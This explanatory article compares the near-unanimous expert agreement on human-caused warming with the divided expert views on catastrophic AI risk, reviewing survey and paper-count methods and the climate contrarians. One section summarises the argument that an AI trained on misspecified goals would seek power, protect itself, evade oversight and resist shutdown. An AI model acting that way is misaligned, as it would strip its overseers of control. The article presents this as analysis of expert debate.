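# Expert consensus and dissent on climate change and on AI risk

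## What it means for experts to agree on a danger

Scientists have publicly warned about both climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Climate specialists agree almost unanimously that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, but leading AI researchers disagree openly about whether the technology could one day cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

One survey from each field shows the contrast. For *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed Earth scientists and independently confirmed the climate expertise of 153 of them. Of those 153, 98.7% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about 2,700 AI researchers in late 2023 how likely an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, would be if machines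 someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 5%, but more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. Prominent individuals disagree even more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero.

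The 98.7% figure for climate change and the 5% figure for AI measure different things. The first is the share of experts who agreed when asked the same question about something that has already happened. The second is the median probability that AI researchers gave for a future disaster. It does not mean that 5% of them expect one, so the two figures do not show that the climate warning has about twenty times the support.

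### How each danger would arise

Sunlight warms the ground and the oceans, which give off the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide, water vapour and methane absorb much of that radiation and send part of it back down, which is the greenhouse effect. Burning coal, oil and gas has raised the carbon dioxide in the air from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420. Less heat now leaves the planet than arrives from the sun, and the surface warms until the two balance again. Judging how much of an observed change is due to a given cause is called attribution. To attribute the recorded warming, scientists compare it with the pattern that each possible cause would leave. A brighter sun would warm both the upper and lower atmosphere, whereas added carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere and warms the air beneath it. Measurements show the second pattern. In 2021 the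 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988, called it "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* describes this as the IPCC's most definitive wording yet.

The argument about AI starts with how developers train a model. They reward outputs that score well, and the aims the model picks up may differ from the ones they had in mind. Grace and colleagues summarised for their respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The next step is what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. A system pursuing almost any aim will get further if it keeps running and gains resources, so a capable system would tend to protect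 itself and acquire power even if nobody had asked it to. Finally, the argument depends on how capable systems become. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises an international assessment of the evidence, explains that for people to lose control, systems would have to become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The same assessment cautions that experts differ widely on how likely this is. There is no century of measurements against which to test the argument. It is a series of inferences about systems more capable than those its proponents can study, and a critic can defeat it by refuting any one step.

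### Consensus, dissent and who is an expert

Consensus here means near-unanimous agreement among the people qualified to judge a specific claim, reached by weighing evidence rather than by negotiating, as diplomats do. Dissent is disagreement with the prevailing expert view by people who claim relevant expertise, so it requires that such a view exist. On climate change it does, and a climate contrarian is someone who publicly rejects the consensus that humans are the main cause of recent warming. There is no prevailing expert view on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so on that question it is more accurate to say that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree with each other than that either of them dissents.

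Agreement by itself proves little. The philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that researchers may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common foe. He asks whether knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, and thinks it probably is when the people who agree mean the same things by their words, share standards of evidence and are socially diverse, and when separate lines of evidence appear to converge. Research on the cause of warming does well on convergence, since physical theory, surface temperatures and the cooling stratosphere all support the same conclusion.

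AI researchers who give similar forecasts may not share an understanding of the question. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another group when they could do so for every *occupation*. The questions sound nearly equivalent, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years, even close agreement on one version would be weak evidence of shared knowledge.

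Anyone measuring expert agreement must also decide whom to ask. An expert on a claim is someone whose training and work bear on it closely enough that their judgement deserves more weight than a well-read outsider's. Experts on the cause of recent warming are fairly easy to find, because the question belongs to an established science whose researchers publish in journals where other specialists check the results. Myers and colleagues used paper counts to gauge expertise and found that agreement generally rose with it, up to 100% among confirmed experts who had each published at least 20 peer-reviewed papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019.

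No comparable count exists for the future of AI. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive, because the question draws on computer science, neuroscience, growth economics, history and the philosophy of probability. At the time, he helped run Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, and was arguing that people should act before a consensus forms, so he had a reason to play down the lack of one. But he makes a good comparison between asking only AI researchers when such systems will arrive and asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know some of what the forecast requires, but building a technology is a different activity from predicting its effects. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting.

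Experts could also be chosen by their familiarity with the argument, which would select different people. In Field's survey of 111 AI professionals and graduate students, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. The safety researchers in the sample knew that idea better but were weaker on some standard machine-learning concepts. The choice between these groups changes the result. Asked on a five-point scale whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, indicating clear disagreement, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is unsurprising, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to make a career of studying it. Critics can therefore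 call safety researchers a biased sample, though safety researchers can answer that the other groups have not read the literature.

Using a stricter definition of expertise to decide whom to ask brings climate scientists closer to unanimity, but it still leaves AI experts divided. Three scientists shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn publicly about superintelligence, and the third, LeCun, dismisses the danger. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this split as a sign of an immature field. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the danger is extreme, but they grant that the disagreement does not establish their thesis.

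One response is to recruit widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. The institute's own summary, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. These groups gave similar answers to questions about the speed and spread of AI. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals within each group, however, disagreed a great deal. Replacing economists with computer scientists would hardly change such a panel's forecasts of AI progress, though Field's figures suggest that adding safety researchers could change its estimates of danger.

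### Four levels of claim

People who agree on one claim about a danger may disagree about another, so "Do experts agree about climate change?" can't be answered until the claim is specified. The table gives example claims at each of four levels, some of which are contested.

| Level | A claim about climate | A claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism real? | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is warming the planet. | A very capable AI with the wrong goal would resist human control. |
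| How large will the effect be? | Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. | By 2047 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. |
| How likely is catastrophe? | There is a 1% chance that warming will end civilisation. | There is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. |
| What should be done? | Governments should tax carbon emissions. | Governments should slow the development of the most capable AI. |

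The well-known climate figures, such as the 97% for agreement in the research literature, belong to the first level, though the word "mostly" in the survey question brings in a little of the second. They don't measure agreement on how hot the planet will get or whether civilisation will survive it. The IPCC's 2021 assessment called human influence "unequivocal" but gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Someone who cites 97% as proof of coming collapse has moved from the first level to the third without evidence. An economist who accepts all of the physics but opposes a carbon tax is not dissenting from climate science.

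The best-known AI figures, such as the 5% median from the 2023 survey, belong to the third level, where one would expect experts in any field to differ. Most of that survey's forecasting questions concern the second level, such as how soon AI will be able to do each of 39 tasks. But AI researchers are divided at the first level too. Grace and colleagues found that 54% considered the problem in Russell's argument very important or among the most important in the field. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Neither question matches the climate one exactly, but both results are far below the climate figure of 98.7%. The gap between the two fields would therefore remain if the surveys asked about the same level.

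Answers at one level also affect answers at the next. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two people who share those conditional estimates could still give very different overall risks, solely because they disagree about how fast AI will progress, which is a question at the second level.

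Experts can agree on what to do about a danger without agreeing on how likely it is. Of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. In Field's survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, yet more than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are consistent, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still worth some work. Researchers no longer agree when the proposed action would require greater sacrifice. Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

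### Disagreement and uncertainty

A wide range of estimates can mean that experts contradict one another or that each of them is unsure, and an average hides the difference. Suppose ten experts each put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, while on a second panel nine experts say zero and the tenth says 100%. Both panels average 10%, but the first agrees that there is a modest risk, while everyone on the second is certain and at least one of them must be wrong.

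For a yes-or-no event there is a simple way to keep the two apart. Write *p* for an individual expert's probability and *m* for the panel's average. Then

*m*(1 − *m*) = the average of *p*(1 − *p*) + the variance of *p*.

The left side is the total uncertainty in the pooled forecast. The first term on the right is the experts' own doubt, and the second is the disagreement between them. The total is 0.09 for both panels, but it comes entirely from doubt in the first panel and entirely from disagreement in the second.

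Economists have long separated the uncertainty of individual forecasters from the disagreement between them. Rich and Tracy (2017) did this with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*. Murphy and colleagues did the same for AI, using questions on which experts gave a range as well as a best guess. Uncertainty within forecasters accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between them for 51%. One question asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. The middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 10% to 50%. A typical expert saw a 50% chance that the true figure would fall between 10% and 43%, a range about as wide as the spread of best guesses across the group.

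IPCC authors jointly endorse a range for the warming expected from doubled carbon dioxide, so their uncertainty is part of what they agree on, whereas experts' individual forecasts about AI conflict. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%, and whatever the median is, those two groups cannot both be well informed about the same event.

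AI researchers may underestimate how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they differed from the typical AI researcher on when machines would surpass people at every task, 44% answered "not much" and 10% "a lot". In the written comments that Murphy and colleagues collected, one expert saw a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

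## How agreement among climate scientists has been measured

The 97% figure for climate science comes from three research teams that reached about the same number by different methods between 2009 and 2013. One asked scientists directly, one sorted them by the public statements they had signed, and one read the abstracts, or summaries, of scientific papers. Researchers use the term "consensus study" for work that measures how many experts or papers support a stated claim.

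Researchers can measure agreement by counting peer-reviewed papers, but authors seldom state what their readers already accept. Researchers can also poll scientists on the exact question, but most people who receive a questionnaire don't answer it.

### Counting papers

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), tested whether scientific societies were playing down dissent in their official statements on warming. She took 928 abstracts from refereed journals that a database listed under "global climate change" for 1993 to 2003, and compared them with the IPCC's position at the time, that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. She sorted the papers into six categories. Explicit endorsements of that position, studies of impacts, and proposals for mitigation (limiting the warming, mainly by cutting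 emissions) made up 75% of the papers, and work on research methods or ancient climates made up the other 25%. No paper fell into the sixth category, rejection of the position. If the 928 were a random sample of a larger literature, finding no rejections would mean, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of that literature rejected the position (three divided by the sample size).

Oreskes's finding that no papers rejected the consensus is stronger evidence than her finding that 75% accepted it, because she assumed that anyone who studies the impacts of warming, or ways to limit it, implicitly accepts that humans are the cause. That is reasonable for studies of how to limit warming, since cutting emissions makes little sense otherwise. But a biologist who studies how fish respond to a warmer sea needs no opinion on why the sea is warming. Her article also gave the search phrase as "climate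 change" instead of "global climate change". The shorter phrase retrieves far more papers, so a reader who tried to repeat the count would have got a different sample. *Science*, which had published the article, corrected the phrase in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005).

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, used a sample more than twelve times as large and classified each abstract by the position its wording expressed. The team searched for "global warming" or "global climate change" in papers from 1991 to 2011 and kept 11,944 abstracts. The raters were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website founded by Cook that rebuts contrarian arguments. They saw only the title and abstract, without the authors' names, the journal or the date, and placed each abstract on a seven-level scale. Level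 1 abstracts explicitly called humans the main cause of recent warming. Level 2 abstracts said humans cause warming but gave no amount, and level 3 abstracts implied it, for instance by assuming that emissions warm the planet. Level 4 abstracts took no position or called the cause uncertain. Levels 5 to 7 ran from implicit rejection to an explicit statement that humans cause less than half of the warming. Two people rated every abstract. They disagreed about the level of endorsement in 33% of cases at first and in 16% after comparing their reasons, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements.

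When Cook and colleagues applied this scale to Oreskes's search phrase and years, they found no rejections among 894 abstracts, as Oreskes had. But only 28% endorsed human causation, compared with 75% in her study, and the other 72% took no position. Schulte (2008) classed 6% of 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 as rejections, including six explicit ones, whereas Cook's team found no explicit rejections over nearly the same period. Coding an abstract takes judgement, and a few disputed papers can change a small percentage a lot.

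### The abstracts that take no position

Of the 11,944 abstracts, 3,896 (32.6%) endorsed human causation, 7,930 (66.4%) took no position, 78 (0.7%) rejected it and 40 (0.3%) called the cause uncertain. To get their headline figure, Cook and colleagues set aside the 66.4% that took no position. That left 33.6% of the sample, and

32.6 ÷ 33.6 = 0.970, or 97.0%.

Of the 4,014 papers that expressed a view, 3,896 endorsed human causation, which gives the published 97.1%. Only one-third of the papers expressed a view, so it is wrong to say that 97% of all climate papers endorse human causation. The same ratings can produce very different percentages depending on what counts as agreement and which papers are included in the denominator.

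| What counts as agreement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract says humans caused most of the warming (critics' count) | about 40 of 11,944 | 0.3% |
| The abstract endorses human causation at any level | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
| The same, leaving out abstracts with no position | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| The same, also leaving out "uncertain" abstracts | 3,896 of 3,974 | 98.0% |
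| The abstract does not reject human causation | 11,866 of 11,944 | 99.3% |

The climatologist David Legates and several co-authors defended the lowest figure, and Ikon London Magazine reprinted a comment that makes the same case. They argue that Cook's team used several definitions of consensus interchangeably, and that only the strictest, that humans caused more than half of recent warming, matches the claim people draw from the study. They are right that the study mixed definitions, since an abstract at level 2 or 3 accepts that humans warm the planet without saying how much, and many contrarians accept that too. But Legates and his co-authors count a paper toward the consensus only if its abstract states a quantity, and hardly any papers on measuring polar ice or reading ancient pollen would do that, whatever the researchers believed.

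Cook and colleagues tried to find out whether abstracts that stated no position concealed doubt by asking the papers' authors. They emailed 8,547 authors, and 1,200 (14%) replied, rating 2,142 full papers on the same scale the volunteers had used for the abstracts. The volunteers had found 791 endorsements and 12 rejections among these papers. The authors reported 1,342 endorsements and 39 rejections, so 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed human causation. Some of the abstracts that stated no position did belong to dissenting papers, but the authors' ratings added a net 551 endorsements and only 27 rejections, a ratio of about twenty to one. The low response rate is the main reason for caution, since the 86% who didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

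Some abstracts may also take no position on the cause of warming because specialists already regard it as settled. Cook and colleagues quote a later essay in which Oreskes observed that scientists usually write about what is still disputed or unanswered. The share of abstracts with no position rose over the 21 years, which is consistent with this explanation.

The economist Richard Tol made different objections in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016). He complained that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for and had not explained how it kept the raters independent of one another. These are fair objections to a project whose raters all accepted the consensus and whose leader wanted the public to know of it. Cook told Scientific American, in *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus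 on Global Warming*, that people who think scientists agree will think it necessary to act. Scientists' ratings of their own papers are somewhat reassuring, because they averaged 0.6 of a level closer to full endorsement than the volunteers' ratings. If the volunteers were biased, they seem to have undercounted endorsements as a result. Tol has said that he has little reason to doubt the consensus.

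Tol had also lowered the estimate by counting abstracts that took no position as non-endorsements and by including polls of people outside climate science. Cook replied in *Consensus on consensus* (2016), written with Oreskes and the leaders of several other consensus studies. They pointed out that counting silence as non-endorsement would also mean there was no consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists rarely state that they accept it. They put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%, depending on the question, the date and the sample, which is more informative than a single figure of 97%.

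The geologist James Powell thought that Cook's method understated agreement. He argued that people who accept a theory can be expected not to say so, and that one should therefore count only the papers that reject it. He looked through 11,602 articles from the first seven months of 2019, found no rejections and reported a consensus of 100%. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) took a similar approach with 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. In a random sample of 3,000, they found four that were sceptical of human causation. They then searched the whole set for words that sceptical papers tend to use and found 28 sceptical papers. They concluded that the consensus in the published literature exceeds 99%.

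The 97% figure from 2013 and the 99% figure from 2021 were calculated differently, so they don't show that agreement rose. Lynas and colleagues counted papers that took no position as part of the consensus, and by that rule Cook's data already gave 99.3%. A better comparison is the share of all sampled papers that reject human causation, which fell from 0.7% to about 0.1%, though the two teams searched slightly differently. These counts are good evidence that dissent on human causation has almost vanished from the journals, but weaker evidence of what each author believes, which can only be learned by asking them.

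### Polling scientists

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago carried out the best-known poll, published in 2009. They invited 10,257 Earth scientists at universities, geological surveys and government laboratories to take a two-minute online survey, and 3,146 (30.7%) responded, nine in ten of them from American institutions. They asked whether average global temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed about the same since before the 1800s, and whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing them. Of all respondents, 90% said that temperatures had risen and 82% said that human activity was a significant factor.

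Doran and Zimmerman's 97% figure comes from a much smaller group, the 79 respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Of the 77 who answered the question about human activity, 75 (97.4%) said yes. With so few people, sampling error alone would allow a true figure anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The question was also loosely worded, so a scientist who thought humans had caused a third of the warming could honestly have answered yes.

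For *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), Anderegg, Prall and colleagues compiled a list of 1,372 researchers who had helped to write scientific assessments or signed public statements about climate change. They used these documents, rather than a questionnaire, to class each researcher as convinced or unconvinced that human emissions had caused much of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. They then took the 908 with at least 20 climate publications and ranked them by number of publications. One of the top 50, three of the top 100 and five of the top 200 were unconvinced, so 97% to 98% of each group were convinced. Changing the cutoff of 20 papers made little difference.

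This design avoids the problem of non-response but has a selection problem, because people who sign public letters are not typical scientists. Physics World reported that Lorraine Whitmarsh, a social scientist then at Cardiff University, welcomed the study but was concerned about how it selected its sample. Sorting everyone into two camps also hides those who are partly persuaded. Anderegg and colleagues acknowledged that expert opinion is more complex than two groups can convey, but defended the simplification as one that society already uses. A more awkward objection is that the method could partly produce its own result. If editors and reviewers turned away good papers by contrarians, the ranking would understate the contrarians' expertise. Paper counts alone can't rule this out, in this study or any other that uses them to measure expertise.

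Bart Verheggen and colleagues published a more detailed poll in 2014. They asked scientists who worked on the physics of climate, its impacts or mitigation what share of the warming since the mid-twentieth century they attributed to greenhouse gases, and 1,868 responded. About half of the respondents had more than ten peer-reviewed publications related to climate, and 90% of that group explicitly named greenhouse gases from human activity as the dominant cause.

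The question was harder than it looks because factories and power stations also emit aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Greenhouse gases may therefore have caused more warming than thermometers recorded, with aerosols cancelling part of it. Verheggen's team found that respondents' estimates depended strongly on how much cooling they attributed to aerosols. Some of the gap between 90% and 97% may come from scientists who had no doubt that humans influence the climate but were unsure how to divide that influence between greenhouse gases and aerosols.

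### Expertise and the wording of the question

Myers and colleagues, including Doran, repeated the Doran and Zimmerman poll about a decade later, so the two polls can show how the views of specialists and other Earth scientists have changed. John Cook, another co-author, reported the newer figures in Monash Lens.

| Group | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% | 84.1% |
| Meteorologists | 64% | 91% |
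| All Earth scientists | 82% | 91.1% |
| Climate specialists | 97.4% | 98.7% |

In both years the specialists agreed more than their colleagues did. This could be because people who know the evidence best find it convincing, or because people who were already convinced chose to specialise in climate, a kind of self-selection that may also occur among AI safety researchers. Between the two polls, economic geologists moved further towards agreement than any other group in the table. They study minerals and fuels and often work for the companies that extract them, so their interests if anything favoured doubt. Growing evidence can explain their shift, but self-selection into climate research cannot, because they did not become climate scientists. Easier wording does not explain the rise either, because the newer question was whether humans are *mostly* responsible, a stricter test than "a significant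 contributing factor". The size of the rise is less certain, because the 2009 percentages for economic geologists and meteorologists are based on 103 and 36 people.

Agreement is also lower for stronger claims. In the 2009 poll, the share of Earth scientists who accepted a significant human role was 8 percentage points below the share who accepted that the planet had warmed. Among experienced researchers, 97.4% agreed in 2009 that human activity was a significant factor, while 90% told Verheggen's team that greenhouse gases were the dominant cause. The samples also differed, so the wording cannot account for the whole gap. Still, the meaning of a consensus figure depends on whether respondents agreed that humans have some influence, a significant influence or the main influence.

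Skeptical Science lists nine consensus studies and argues that similar results from different methods make the conclusion robust. The argument is mostly persuasive, although several of the studies share authors and most use publication as a test of expertise. Dan Kahan, who studies risk perception at Yale, admired the design of Cook's study but wrote on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that it added little to what scholars already knew about scientific opinion. He had a point, because earlier polls and counts had reached the same answer by 2013.

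### How agreement formed

Climate scientists in the 1970s more often expected warming than cooling, contrary to a popular story that they predicted an ice age and later reversed themselves. In 2008, Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck checked the story by reading the peer-reviewed literature from 1965 to 1979. They found 44 papers that pointed to warming, 20 that were neutral and seven that pointed to cooling. Warming was therefore the leading view, but at 62% of the papers it was not yet a consensus.

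Experts at the time were similarly unsure. In 1978 the US National Defense University combined the forecasts of 24 of them. Most expected some warming by 2000 and named carbon dioxide as the main cause, but the combined forecast still included a 35% chance of cooling. The planet warmed by about 0.4 °C between 1970 and 2000, close to a scenario they had given a 25% chance.

By around 1990 few scientists expected cooling. The publisher Cutter Information Corporation wrote to 1,500 people who had attended climate conferences, and 331 replied from 41 countries. Most agreed that warming had begun, and only 1.9% predicted a cooler planet over the next century. They disagreed much more about how much the planet would warm. About 30% thought warming of 2 °C within a hundred years was less than 50% likely, while almost 40% thought it was at least 75% likely. Another poll, in 1991, asked ocean and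 atmospheric scientists whether there was "little doubt among scientists" that the planet would warm. Of the 118 who answered, 73 agreed and 36 disagreed, but the pollsters had written to about 4,000, so the 3% response rate makes the result very weak evidence of what these scientists thought.

Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, who worked at a German coastal research institute, put similar questions to climate scientists several times. In 1996 they posted a questionnaire to 1,000 people in Germany, the United States and Canada, and 40% replied. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7 (strong disagreement), the statement that global warming was already under way scored an average of 3.4, just on the agreeing side of the midpoint, and the statement that it would happen in the future scored 2.6. Their 2003 survey was online and received 530 responses from 27 countries. Critics alleged that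 someone had shared the survey's password with a mailing list of contrarians, which could have let non-scientists take part. Bray and von Storch ran statistical tests and said they found no significant irregularities. By 2008, about 84% of their respondents were largely or entirely convinced that human activity causes most recent or near-future climate change.

Poll results depend on who replies, and paper counts depend on how someone codes the abstracts. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid both problems in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) by using only the citations between papers. They assumed that rival camps mostly cite their own members, and that this division fades once one side wins or researchers lose interest in the question. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) describes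 the procedure and applies it to a different literature.

1. Choose search terms and collect all the papers that a database returns for them.
2. Build a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link between two points.
3. Divide the network into moving windows of time. Adams and Light set the width of each window by the typical age of the papers that authors were citing.
4. In each window, use an algorithm to find communities, which are groups of papers with many links inside the group and few to the outside.
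5. Calculate the network's modularity, a score for how sharply it splits into those communities, and adjust it for the number of papers, because the size of a network affects the score.
6. Follow the score over time. A high score suggests rivalry, and a fall to a lasting low level suggests consensus.

Modularity, written *Q*, compares the share of links that stay inside communities with the share one would expect if papers cited one another at random:

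*Q* = (actual share of links inside communities) − (share expected by chance).

Suppose a field has two communities of equal size, with equal numbers of citations. By chance, half of all citations would stay inside a community. *Q* is the actual share that stays inside minus this expected share. If the two communities never cite each other, *Q* = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If 55% of citations stay inside, *Q* = 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, and the division has almost disappeared. SOCI 424's *Clusters*, a set of university lecture slides, uses these two values to illustrate rivalry and consensus.

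For research on the human causes of climate change, the score starts high, drops steeply and then stays low. Cook and colleagues summarise the result as a consensus that formed in the early 1990s, and adams and Light place the IPCC's 1995 report just after the steep drop. Shwed and Bearman call this path a spiral, in which researchers settle an initial dispute quickly and go on to new questions that build on the answer, so the literature grows without splitting again. They contrast it with research on smoking in the 1950s, which kept returning to old questions. If most climate abstracts don't mention the cause of warming because their authors have moved on to other problems, one would also expect a spiral.

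Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats a missing citation as disagreement and every citation as approval, although scientists often cite a paper in order to attack it. Two camps that argued constantly might then look like one community. Shwed and Bearman (2012) answered in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that their critics had misunderstood what the communities represent, and that sorting friendly from hostile citations would require expert judgement, which their procedure was meant to avoid. Without that judgement, a low score can show that a field has stopped dividing but not which conclusion it reached. Adams and Light had to read the most-cited papers in their own case to identify the conclusion.

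Citation patterns also suggest an earlier date for agreement than the polls do. In 1996, after the divisions in the citation network had closed, Bray and von Storch's respondents still agreed only weakly that warming had begun. The two results are compatible if researchers began to build on a shared explanation several years before most of them were ready to call it established.

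## Who disputes the climate consensus

Very few climate specialists doubt that people are the main cause of recent warming. The dissenters who appear in newspapers and government reports are a larger group that includes a few climate scientists with long publication records, along with economists, geologists, politicians and business people.

People who dispute the climate consensus reject different parts of it. Some deny that the planet is warming or that humans are the main cause, and only they are contrarians in the strict sense. Others accept some human influence but dispute how large it is, how much harm it will do or whether cutting emissions is worth the cost. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) cites research showing that public arguments have moved from the cause of warming towards its impacts,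 possibly as a deliberate strategy. It also cites an analysis of internal documents from 19 contrarian organisations, whose private discussions still focused on the science.

### Credentials and connections

In 2010, Anderegg's team compiled a list of 1,372 researchers, of whom 472, about a third, had signed statements doubting the human role in warming. That share is a poor measure of scientific opinion, because petition organisers seek out signatures. About 80% of the 472 had published fewer than 20 papers on climate, compared with under 10% of the researchers convinced of human-caused warming.

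Some critics charged that journals had rejected good work by dissenters. Anderegg and colleagues replied with evidence about training. In a sample of the unconvinced group, 30% had no documented PhD or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with about 5% in a separate survey of scientists who had published on climate. Nearly half of the remaining dissenters specialised in geology. Editors could still have treated individual papers unfairly, but the two groups differed in background before any editor saw their work. Other critics thought that only specialists in attribution should count as experts. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this rule would greatly shorten the convinced list and leave almost nobody on the unconvinced one.

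Some public statements exaggerated the number of dissenters. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which claimed to refute the consensus, had 105 signatories. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied signing it.

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the origins of organised dissent in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). One of their main subjects is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute money for medical research. In 1984 he and two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. Within a few years the institute was disputing the evidence on global warming. Another physicist, Fred Singer, challenged research on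 both second-hand smoke and climate. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men acted mainly from political conviction, since they had spent the Cold War opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. Like the tobacco industry before them, they kept questions looking open, which didn't require a rival theory.

The book is a history of a small circle of people, so it can't establish what motivates dissenters today, and a scientist funded by industry may still be right. But it helps explain how institutions came to promote a position with so little support in the journals.

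### Visibility in the media

Petersen and his co-authors measured how much attention dissenters receive. They merged three lists: keynote speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate regulation; lead authors of a 2015 report by a contrarian panel that models its name on the IPCC's; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. They called the resulting 386 people contrarians, although the lists also include people who dispute only the impacts of warming. For comparison, they took the 386 most-cited authors in a database of about 200,000 climate papers. They searched for all 772 names in about 100,000 media articles published up to 2016.

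| Measure | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (224 people in each group) | 3,367 | 12,665 |
| Citations to those papers (224 in each group) | 130,833 | 992,206 |
| Articles in all media (386 in each group) | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets (386 in each group) | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| Articles in the same outlets (224 in each group) | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The rows with 224 people exclude the 162 contrarians with no climate paper in the database and compare the rest with the 224 most-cited scientists. The study's *Addendum* explains that papers in neighbouring fields such as meteorology did not count, so the table may understate some dissenters' wider scientific records.

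Contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists, but almost all of that advantage came from blogs and smaller outlets. The gap also partly reflects how Petersen and colleagues chose the two groups. They picked the scientists for their citations, while the contrarians included conference speakers and people profiled on a watchdog site, who were likely to be well known already. The selection explains the mainstream figures less easily. Among people who had published on climate, the scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles than the contrarians, though the scientists' work had been cited more than seven times as often. Some journalists may have been seeking balance and, with few published dissenters to choose from, would have returned to the same names.

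### Judith Curry's criticism of consensus building

The climatologist Judith Curry, formerly of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has published widely and accepts that greenhouse gases warm the planet. She has argued that the IPCC is too confident in attributing more than half of recent warming to people. More broadly, she criticizes how scientists came to issue joint conclusions at all.

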